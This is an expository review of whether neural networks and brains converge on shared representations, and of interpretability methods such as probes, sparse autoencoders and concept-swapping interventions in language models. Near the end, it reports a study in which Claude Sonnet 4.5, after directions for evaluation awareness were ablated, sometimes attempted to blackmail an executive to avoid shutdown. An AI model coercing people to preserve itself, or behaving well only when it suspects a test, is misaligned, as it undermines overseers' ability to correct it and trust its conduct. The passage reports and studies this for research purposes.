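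Agreement about neighbours can still be useful. Saha and colleagues used 800 pairs of pictures and captions to rotate the representations of two vision models and two language models into a common space. In that space, they could match a new caption to the right picture out of 200 in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 52.5 per cent for CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. CLIP was clearly better at matching pictures to captions (58 per cent against 41.5). A simple rotation can therefore match many of the representations of models trained separately on pictures and text.

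### Why capable models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The most important is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to distinguish day from night can rely on average brightness, but this won't help a network recognise faces or judge distances. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And although a large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, training tends to favour simple solutions.

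These arguments make it plausible that fewer representations are suitable as networks become more capable, but not that only one remains. The networks trained on navigation tracked position equally well with and without grid-like units.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Their example is a contrastive network, which learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of its responses to observations *a* and *b* approaches

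log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose waves are present 10 per cent of the time and gulls 20 per cent. They would coincide 2 per cent of the time by chance, so if they actually coincide 8 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text. A network trained on either would then learn the same inner products.

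Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one, since thousands of photographs fit the caption "a gull". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two systems can align only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions aligned better with the pictures. The idea also seems to work for colour. Distances between colours calculated from how often they occur together in images resemble those calculated from text, and both resemble human judgements of colour similarity.

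*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, but the formula above partly resolves it by specifying a set of inner products that a representation could approach.

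A more serious objection is that alignment doesn't determine what a representation is about. If dogs always appeared on leads in the training pictures, two networks could align perfectly whether both responded to dogs, to leads or to either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for determining what a representation is about, and suggests an analysis based on how a system uses its representations in tasks. Without such a criterion, even a perfect alignment score wouldn't show that two networks had learned the structure of the world rather than the same accidental pattern in their data.

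### Filters that recur across networks

Most of this evidence concerns activity, but networks could also have similar weights. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) studied convolutional networks, which pass small grids of weights called filters across an image. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers to classify photographs and calculated the main ways the filters in each layer varied.

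Nearly the same set of patterns appeared in every layer from the second onwards, with filters three, five or seven pixels across, and in networks trained on three different collections of photographs. Guth and Ménard then fixed the patterns in advance and let a network learn only how to combine its filtered images, and the network recovered most of its performance. The learned combinations were also similar across collections of photographs, though less so than the filters. To compare them, the researchers first had to rotate one network's representations to match the other's, because each layer's weights depend on the arbitrary arrangement of units in the layer before.

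The patterns appeared even when the photographs had random labels, so networks don't need to learn about objects to develop them. This is good evidence that part of what networks learn is general, but that part seems to reflect simple regularities in photographs, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, rather than a model of the world. Guth and Ménard also used only natural images and one family of networks. Training on images with very different statistics would help show how much the patterns depend on the images and how much on the architecture.

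### Dimensions shared by networks and brains

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined whether the features that networks share are also the ones that make them resemble the brain. They measured how consistently hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions in the networks' activity, reappeared across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They then compared these dimensions with human fMRI recordings. The dimensions most similar to brain activity were those that many networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

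This counts against the idea that networks resemble the brain because of a particular architecture or task, since the most brain-like dimensions should then have been specific to networks with that architecture or task. But the result doesn't mean that ten dimensions account for most of what visual cortex does. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that the variance of cortical responses to natural scenes follows a power law, declining gradually across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions.

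Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 dimensions and the variance of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth has a tenth of the variance of the first. The first ten dimensions then contain about 30 per cent of the total variance. But linear CKA weights each dimension by the square of its variance, so the first ten receive about 94 per cent of the weight. If a network's most universal dimensions are also among its highest-variance ones, removing nearly all the others could still leave a high similarity score.

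The scale-free study also found that people share these many dimensions once their responses are aligned using hyperalignment, which relies on people having seen the same stimuli. People may therefore share many more dimensions with one another than the few that explain most of a network's similarity score.

A power law alone is a weak form of similarity. *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) describes power laws over thousands of dimensions in both species, but a mouse and a person could have the same distribution of variance even if their strongest dimensions represented completely different features of a scene.

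### What the universal dimensions contain

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied the content of shared dimensions using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of images from activity in the layer before the output. They then looked for 50 dimensions that would reproduce these similarities:

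*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ.

Here *S* is the table of similarities, and *W* gives each image a score of zero or more on each dimension. For example, a strawberry might score 0.9 on a food dimension and 0.8 on a red dimension, while a fire engine might score 0 on food and 0.7 on red. If they share no other dimension, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. They defined a dimension's universality as its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance. The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached only 64 per cent of that practical maximum.

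Volunteers then looked at the images with the highest scores on 1,059 representative dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped images by a concept such as animals or food, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Yet universal dimensions contributed no more than model-specific ones to a model's own table of similarities, so much of each model's geometry is specific to that model.

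Models with more universal dimensions on average better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area important for recognising objects (*r* = 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out (*r* = 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into halves, the more universal half predicted macaque activity better. It also predicted 42 per cent of human choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. Comparing halves of the same model gives stronger evidence than the correlations across models, because models with low universality may differ from the rest in many other ways.

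Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor in a model's design or training explains universality. Universality was unrelated to the number of parameters (*r* = 0.08) or to accuracy on a standard classification test. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models were more alike, but they measured ability by performance across many tasks. Performance on one test may not reveal how general a model is.

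The conclusion seems too strong for training tasks. Mahner and colleagues compared 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth or removing noise from a picture. The type of task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in universality, and object and scene recognition produced the most universal dimensions. Another model, trained only on faces, scored 0.056, while similar models trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Some comparisons that found no significant effect included only nine or ten models, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

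Universality also depends on which models are compared. Most of the 162 models learned from photographs people had taken, and many learned to sort them into categories people had named. A dimension that separates animals from tools would help most of these models, so it would count as universal even if it were useless to a system with other purposes. Mahner and colleagues got similar rankings when they repeated the analysis without whole families of models, but excluding families wouldn't remove a bias that all of them share.

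### A common geometry across eight people

Researchers usually align two people's brain activity by showing both people the same pictures. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried to align brain activity without matched pictures. They used fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw up to 10,000 photographs as many as three times.

For each person, the researchers trained a separate encoder, a program that compresses brain activity into a shorter list of numbers, to give similar results whenever that person saw the same photograph again. They then looked for a rotation or reflection that would make one person's responses match another's. The program grouped each person's responses into clusters, paired the clusters by their distances from one another, and used the pairs to estimate a rotation. It improved the estimate by repeatedly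 matching each rotated response with its nearest neighbours in the other person. Because the result depended on the random starting point, the researchers generated ten candidates for each pair of people and chose those most consistent across the group, so that rotating from person A to B and then to C gave nearly the same result as rotating from A to C directly.

This can work only if the arrangement of responses is irregular. An irregular shape may fit over an identical copy in only one way, but a square fits in eight, counting reflections, so its shape doesn't determine which corner corresponds to which.

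The researchers tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that had played no part in training. They used one person's response to a photograph to look for the same photograph among another person's responses:

| Method | Average rank of the correct photograph | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 258 | 0.2% |
| Compressed fMRI responses without alignment | 189 | 0.7% |
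| Alignment through the best-ranked vision model | 5.5 | 48% |
| Rotation learned without matched photographs | 2.7 | 78% |
| Rotation learned with matched photographs | 1.7 | 88% |

The last two rows differ only slightly, which means that the geometry alone contained nearly all the information needed to align two people. The distances between responses had an average correlation of only 0.63 between people. Identifying a photograph can still succeed when the overall geometries differ, because it requires only that the correct response be closer than the others.

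However, the result doesn't favour the Platonic hypothesis over its rival, which attributes alignment to shared conditions and would also predict similar geometries in these eight people. All eight had human eyes and brains, and presumably much experience of the same kinds of objects. The photographs they saw also came from the same collection, so each person's set probably contained similar proportions of people, animals and food.

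### Images on which brains and models agree

Saha and colleagues had found that different vision models respond more similarly to typical pictures than to unusual ones. They then applied the same method to fMRI recordings from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs, scoring each photograph by how similar the people's responses were after alignment.

The photographs' agreement scores across brains showed little correlation with their scores across models, even in higher visual areas, whose role is closest to what the models learn to do. We might expect a stronger correlation if brains and models were approaching the same representation. Within the brain, scores tended to be similar among early visual areas and among higher areas, but much less similar between the two groups.

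Noise could explain part of this. Recordings from four people give only a rough estimate of how similarly people's brains respond to one photograph, and unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The agreement between neighbouring brain areas suggests that the scores are not pure noise, but these areas belong to the same four people, so a lapse in one person's attention, for example, could affect several areas at once. Comparing scores calculated separately for two groups of people would show how reliable the scores are.

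Saha and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hosseini and colleagues, which found that models diverge from brains on the same images that the models disagree about. Both findings can be true, because models could resemble brains most on the images they agree about even if people mainly disagree about different images than models do. Saha and colleagues suggest that current collections of models vary in ways, such as architecture, that don't correspond to how people vary.

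### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues propose a different explanation for alignment, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. *Umwelt* is the German biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. According to the hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its senses, surroundings, body, goals and available energy. For an artificial network, the corresponding conditions are its architecture, training data and training task. Two systems align to the extent that their conditions overlap, so some systems will share some representations, but there is no single representation that all of them approach.

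Bosch and colleagues think that recent studies found so much alignment because they tested models in a human-centred Umwelt. The models are trained on photographs that people took of human surroundings, to do tasks that people find useful, and many have architectures inspired by the human visual system. This also explains why language models align with vision models, since people write about the same objects and events that they photograph. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' preference for human-like systems could produce convergence, and Mahner and colleagues list a similar bias among the limitations of their study.

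One of Mahner and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. Of nine models trained further to match human similarity judgements, eight became more universal. If most of the other models already have a human-centred Umwelt, making a model more human-like should make it more like them too. Mahner and colleagues instead treat the result as evidence that universal dimensions capture something about biological vision.

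The hypotheses also explain differences between systems in opposite ways. On the strongest version of the Platonic view, a representation that other good systems don't share is a mistake or a sign of incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. For instance, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, which is a good compromise because processing the whole visual field in equal detail would require a brain about ten times larger.

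Huh and colleagues could accept many of these examples. They expect alignment only to the extent that systems receive the same information, and birds that sense magnetic fields and bees that see ultraviolet receive information that people don't. They also exclude systems built for a single purpose, which might work better with shortcuts. But the more exceptions they allow, the less the hypothesis predicts about animals. If a bee counts as a single-purpose system, for example, the hypothesis predicts nothing about bees, so their differences from people are no evidence against it.

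The Umwelt hypothesis has the opposite problem, because it can explain almost any result. If two systems align, their conditions must have overlapped in some important way, and if they don't, some condition must have differed. Bosch and colleagues even allow that a few representations might be universal because all animals share certain needs, such as detecting solid obstacles. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to say in advance which conditions matter and how much alignment to expect.

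### Where the predictions differ

The Platonic hypothesis and the view of Bosch and colleagues differ most clearly on systems that receive the same information but have different goals or limits. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that these systems will become more alike as they grow larger and learn to do more tasks. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain, and think that giving a bee more brain capacity and more data would not give it human representations. They allow that one enormous model might contain every Umwelt, but predict that only parts of it would resemble any particular animal's representations.

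An experiment could test this by training networks on the same recordings of a meadow, including ultraviolet light. Some networks would learn a bee's tasks, such as finding flowers, and others would learn the tasks of a bird that hunts insects. The researchers would then enlarge the networks and add more tasks within each group. If the two groups became steadily more alike, and the larger networks also more closely resembled the visual systems of both animals, this would support the Platonic hypothesis. If each group came to resemble its own animal's visual system but not the other's, this would support the Umwelt hypothesis.

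The closest comparison is Mahner and colleagues' analysis of 23 networks trained on different tasks with the same images. Task had a large effect, which fits the Umwelt hypothesis. But each network learned only one task, and the Platonic hypothesis applies to systems that learn many.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if greater size and ability push models towards an ideal representation that brains share, then larger and more capable models should align better with brains. Existing models can be used to test this. For vision, Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that better performance doesn't necessarily bring better alignment with the brain. This counts against the idea that brains and models are approaching the same representation, but models could still converge with one another.

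## How a representation is identified inside a trained network

Similarity scores compare whole systems, so they don't show which part of a network carries a particular feature or whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers run the network on chosen inputs and look for a unit or direction whose activity varies with the feature and little else. They then change that activity and check whether the network's output changes as predicted. Smith and Frank's criteria for a labelled line in taste also require evidence of both specificity and the effect of an intervention.

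Most of this research now concerns language models. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the state. Every layer computes an update from the state and adds it to the state, which can also take in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is usually one with a high score.

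*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four ways researchers use the name of this field, mechanistic interpretability. The narrowest technical definition requires a claim about cause and effect, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. Finding a feature in a model's activity is far easier than showing that the model uses it, so much of the difficulty is in meeting the narrower definition.

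### Inputs and probes

Sentences containing the word "spider" are not enough to test whether a model represents spiders, because a direction that responds to them might detect only the word. It helps to add phrases such as "the animal that spins webs", which imply a spider without naming it, and to vary the rest of the sentence. The choice of inputs can affect what researchers find, just as the choice of stimuli in taste research affected which classes of neuron researchers saw.

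The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average state for other animals from the average state for spiders. Another is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers in the state:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

If training succeeds, the score is positive when the text implies a spider and negative when it doesn't. As with brain recordings, the score may reflect information that the system never uses.

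A probe can also succeed by learning the task rather than by reading information the model already represents. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, which the model is unlikely to represent, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 96 per cent accuracy and learns the random labels with 92 per cent accuracy, while a simpler probe scores 94 and 60. The simpler probe's result is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because the first probe can evidently memorise most arbitrary labels.

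### More features than units

Single units would be the easiest things to identify, but many units respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Two units, for example, can represent three features:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
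| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later stage multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the score is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a rule that treats a feature as present when its score is positive gets the right answer. If A and B are both present, their patterns add to (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. But if all three are present, the patterns cancel and both units are at zero, as they would be with no feature present. Superposition therefore works well only when few features occur together.

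This is a combinatorial code with the added difficulty that nobody has a list of the features. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the states of the first, that rewrites each state *h* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. One common version minimises

‖*h* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is a direction and *fᵢ*, which can't be negative, is the amount of it in the state. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. Other versions allow a fixed number of directions, such as 32, to be active at once. Given enough states from the example, an autoencoder with three directions should recover A, B and C. Somebody then has to work out what each direction responds to, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

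The result depends partly on choices unrelated to the model. The researcher sets the number of directions in the dictionary, so a dictionary of 32,768 features is not evidence that the model has that many. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes a single dictionary for several language models, cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

Neuroscientists also have to separate overlapping signals, and Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a related method for doing this in biological neurons. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond to both the value of a stimulus and its salience (how much it stands out), and the method separated these two components. Ba asks whether the components that such methods extract are the true ones. Researchers can sometimes answer this with an intervention, but not by showing that the components reconstruct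 the original signal well.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers use three main interventions. Ablation removes a feature from the network's state *h*. If the feature is a direction *v* of length 1, the new state is *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *h*·*v* is the amount of the feature in *h*. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the feature, giving *h* + α*v*. Patching replaces part of the state with activity from a different input.

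Superposition makes all three less precise than they look. In the two-unit example, suppose only B is present and a researcher ablates A. The pattern for B changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and B's score falls from 1 to 0.75, even though A was absent.

Some interventions also give stronger evidence than others. A model may fail after an ablation because everything it does depended on the missing direction, as the circuit depended on the imaginary pacemaker neuron. Patching one concept over another is a harder test because it should produce a particular new answer rather than just any wrong one.

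### Replacing a spider with an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. It could produce this answer by first identifying the animal and then recalling how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a representation of it would be an unspoken intermediate step.

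To look for one, they developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A small change to the state in a middle layer causes some change in the final state, and a table of numbers, *J*, describes this relation approximately. They averaged *J* over 1,000 texts to remove effects specific to any one of them. The lens then gives

token scores ≈ *UJh*,

where *U* is the table that the model uses to turn final states into token scores. (The full method also rescales the state before applying *U*.) Each token therefore has its own direction in each middle layer, and increasing the state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token now or later.

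The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the state. In general, the new state is

*h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*),

where *V* contains the two directions, *c* lists how much of each the state contains, and *c*′ is the same list in reverse order. An invented state with only three numbers shows how this works. If the spider direction is (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (4.6, 0.8, 2) equals

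4 × spider + 1 × ant + (0, 0, 2).

Exchanging the 4 and the 1 gives (3.4, 3.2, 2). The last number belongs to neither direction, so it stays the same.

In the real model, the exchange changed the most likely answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. A model damaged by the intervention could have given any wrong answer, so the right answer for an ant is good evidence that later layers used the concept.

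The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate, each time replacing the intermediate with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the directions for intermediate concepts, such as the animal, typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the directions for the answers. This is expected if the model identifies the animal before retrieving its number of legs. If the spider direction had worked because it contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

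*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, considers a related explanation. Given a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a direction for capital cities to a general direction for French things, reaching "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely. But when his team reproduced the method on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some of the prompts he examined. The two-step explanation may therefore be right for many prompts but not all.

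Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether their lens had found the part of the representation that mattered. They made a separate probe for each intermediate concept by averaging states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then divided the probe into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, and exchanged each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers exchanged | Trials that gave the expected new answer |
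|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe that lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens directions held at their normal values | 6% |

The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, yet it had most of the effect. The last row shows that the remainder worked mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers. Most of the activity that varied with the concept therefore had little direct influence on the answer. A researcher using only a probe could not have known this.

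### A representation that some tasks ignore

The same representation can matter for one task and not for another. In another experiment, Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

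The lens found the name of the language about equally often in all these tasks. A probe would have detected the language in every case, although the model's output depended on this representation only when the task was to report the language or draw a conclusion from it. The model must therefore use some other representation of Spanish to write Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

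Sometimes nothing appeared in the lens until a question made the information relevant. To continue a passage with lines of equal length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and altering the number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. An experimenter who tested only the first task might have concluded that the model had no reportable representation of line length.

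### Whether features recur across models

If different models contain the same features, identifying a feature in one model would help researchers understand others. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this overlap for single units. They distinguish several ways two models can be alike. The models might give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual units that do the same job.

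The last of these is the strictest, so they tested it under favourable conditions. They compared five copies of a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. For each unit in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the other copies, using 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the activity of the other copies' layers, and calculated

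excess correlation = average best match − average best match after rotation.

A high excess shows that individual units correspond, not just whole layers. For example, a unit whose best matches average 0.8 before rotation and 0.25 after would have an excess of 0.55.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 units, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess above 0.5, compared with about 4 per cent in a smaller version of GPT-2. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but it would have to be much lower for most units to count as universal.

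The units that did recur were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, to a token that followed a comma, or to medical text. Others affected the output in a specific way, such as making the next token less likely to be a year. Many had near duplicates in the same model, which is a problem for ablation because removing one unit may change little if others have the same effect.

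The models may have shared many features despite the low percentage, because under superposition two models could represent the same feature along directions that involve different units. More recent studies therefore compare directions, but these are also hard to match across models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder defines its features for one model, so nothing links feature 500 in one dictionary to feature 500 in another.

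*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activity of different models into a shared space and trains one autoencoder there. The autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once, from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. It left 13 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in these four models and 11 per cent in OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

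The result for OLMo suggests that the dictionary captures something general about language models. But a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a feature means the same thing in each model, or that the models use it. In the experiments on Claude, a small share of the variance had most of the effect, so the 11 to 15 per cent missing from the reconstruction could matter. *One Adapter Pair per Model* therefore also describes tests of whether two models activate the same features on matching inputs, and of how much worse a model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activity.

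*What, Where, and How* argues that universality is several questions with different answers, though researchers have mostly treated it as a single yes-or-no question. The paper studies models of computer code and compares how much each model's processing of different programming languages has in common. The ranking was consistent across models, but the amount differed. A claim that models share their features could therefore hold for the ranking but not for the amount.

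### A comparison with the brain's workspace

According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues think their lens directions play a similar role in language models, but they take no position on whether this involves subjective experience.

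Four kinds of evidence support the comparison:

- **Many uses:** The researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked different questions about them. When China replaced France, for example, the capital, language and continent all changed to China's. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange.
- **Broadcasting:** Later layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, so the signals were well placed to affect many processes.
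- **Limited capacity:** When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the lens at any point.
- **Sudden entry:** The researchers gave the model an artificial mixture of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers its activity followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

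The last result resembles what neuroscientists call ignition. A stimulus near the threshold of awareness sometimes sets off sustained activity across much of the brain and sometimes causes only a brief local response, with little in between.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory and discussed the study with Jack Lindsey while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they regard the study as a landmark but list several differences between the brain and language models. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between areas, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction before it outputs each token and can loop only by reading its own output.

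The two workspaces may also use different coding schemes. Dehaene and Naccache predict that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, with long axons that reach distant areas. In the language model, the lens directions use the same units as everything else. Dehaene and Naccache say that recording many neurons in the prefrontal cortex could show whether the brain also uses overlapping directions, but they think its physical constraints more likely favoured specialised cells.

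A brain and a language model could therefore share a function without sharing a code. The evidence for a shared function is indirect, because nobody presented the same stimuli to people and to Claude and compared the activity. The researchers instead looked for properties that the theory had already specified. They found many of them in one set of directions, which is impressive because they had chosen those directions only for their effect on what the model could say. But other theories of the brain might predict some of the same properties.

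### Strongly represented features may not be the most important

Researchers often find features by looking for the directions along which activity varies most. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues have shown why this can mislead. They trained networks to compute several features of an input, some simple and some complex. The networks learned to compute them equally well, but the simple features accounted for much more of the variance in their activity. The order in which a network learned the features also affected how much variance each one accounted for.

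A hypothetical network with two units shows how much a feature's variance can affect a similarity score. Unit 1 is at 3 when a simple feature is present and −3 when it is absent, while unit 2 is at 1 or −1 depending on whether a complex feature is present. The features occur independently, each half of the time, and the network's task requires both. The simple feature's variance is 9 and the complex feature's is 1, so the simple feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Linear CKA between this network and one that represents only the simple feature is 9/√82, or 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, even though the second network lacks half of the relevant information. For a network that represents only the complex feature, the score is 1/√82, or 0.11.

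The same bias could affect sparse autoencoders, since they are trained to explain variance. It could also affect comparisons between networks and brains, because two systems may share the simple features and differ on the complex ones. Probes can still be useful, since a probe could decode both features perfectly in Lampinen and colleagues' example. But their result means that the strength of a representation is poor evidence of how much the network relies on it. Interventions test this reliance directly by measuring the effect on the output.

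### Interventions can create states that never occur

Interventions can put a network into a state it would never enter by itself. After the swap in the spider experiment, the state contained a strong signal for "ant" alongside whatever the rest of the prompt had contributed about spinning webs, and text rarely combines the two. If later layers respond unpredictably to unfamiliar states, the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

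Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had a similar problem with a unit in GPT-2 that seemed to control how certain the model's predictions were. Fixing the unit's activity at high values generally made the predictions less certain, but in some cases raising it made them more certain. The researchers warn that the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the unit to manage uncertainty in general.

Nanda adds that lens directions are only approximations. An ablation may remove just part of a concept, and subtracting more to compensate also subtracts more of the error. His team steered Qwen away from some Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which the lens had found in ambiguous sentences. The model then became worse at working out the context. He calls this decent evidence that the directions had a causal role, but says it is always hard to rule out that steering has simply broken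 the model.

An intervention can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the proposed representation. Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 to 13. They concluded that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda replies that the ablation may mainly have stopped the model from writing such words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects some effect beyond this, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

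The best reply to these objections is to predict a specific change and check what stays the same. If exchanging Spanish and French had broken the model, it would probably not have continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Researchers can also compare an intervention with a random change of the same size. When Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues ablated the strongest lens directions, accuracy on problems with several steps fell, to almost zero in the most severe version. The same ablation hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a passage was positive or negative, whereas damage to the whole model should have harmed both kinds of task.

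### Complete access and the microprocessor

These checks are possible because researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, every activation and every step of training. Running the same input again gives almost exactly the same activity, so any difference after an intervention must come from the intervention. A finished model's weights also stay fixed unless somebody trains it further, so its responses don't drift as those in the piriform cortex do.

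Researchers can also hold one part of a network's activity constant while they change another. Experiments on Claude used this method to show that the remainder of each probe worked mainly through the lens directions. By contrast, a laser aimed at a mouse's taste cortex excites many neurons at once, and nobody can hold the rest of the brain at its normal values. Researchers exchanged one concept for another in Claude, but Dehaene and Naccache say that doing this with conscious thoughts "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

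Even complete access to a system may not be enough to reveal how it works. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three early video games. They could record everything, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen, although that was not their function. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were specialized for that game, but they were parts of circuits that perform simple operations for any program. The methods found a lot of structure but did not show how the chip processed information.

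Simon and colleagues similarly think that complexity is the main obstacle to understanding networks, since nothing about them is hidden. However, Jonas and Kording's example counts more strongly against some methods than others. Disabling a transistor shows only that a game needs it, whereas exchanging two concepts in a network tests a claim about what its activity means, because the researcher has to predict which new answer will appear. A rough equivalent for the chip would be to change the number stored for a player's lives and see whether the game then allowed that many.

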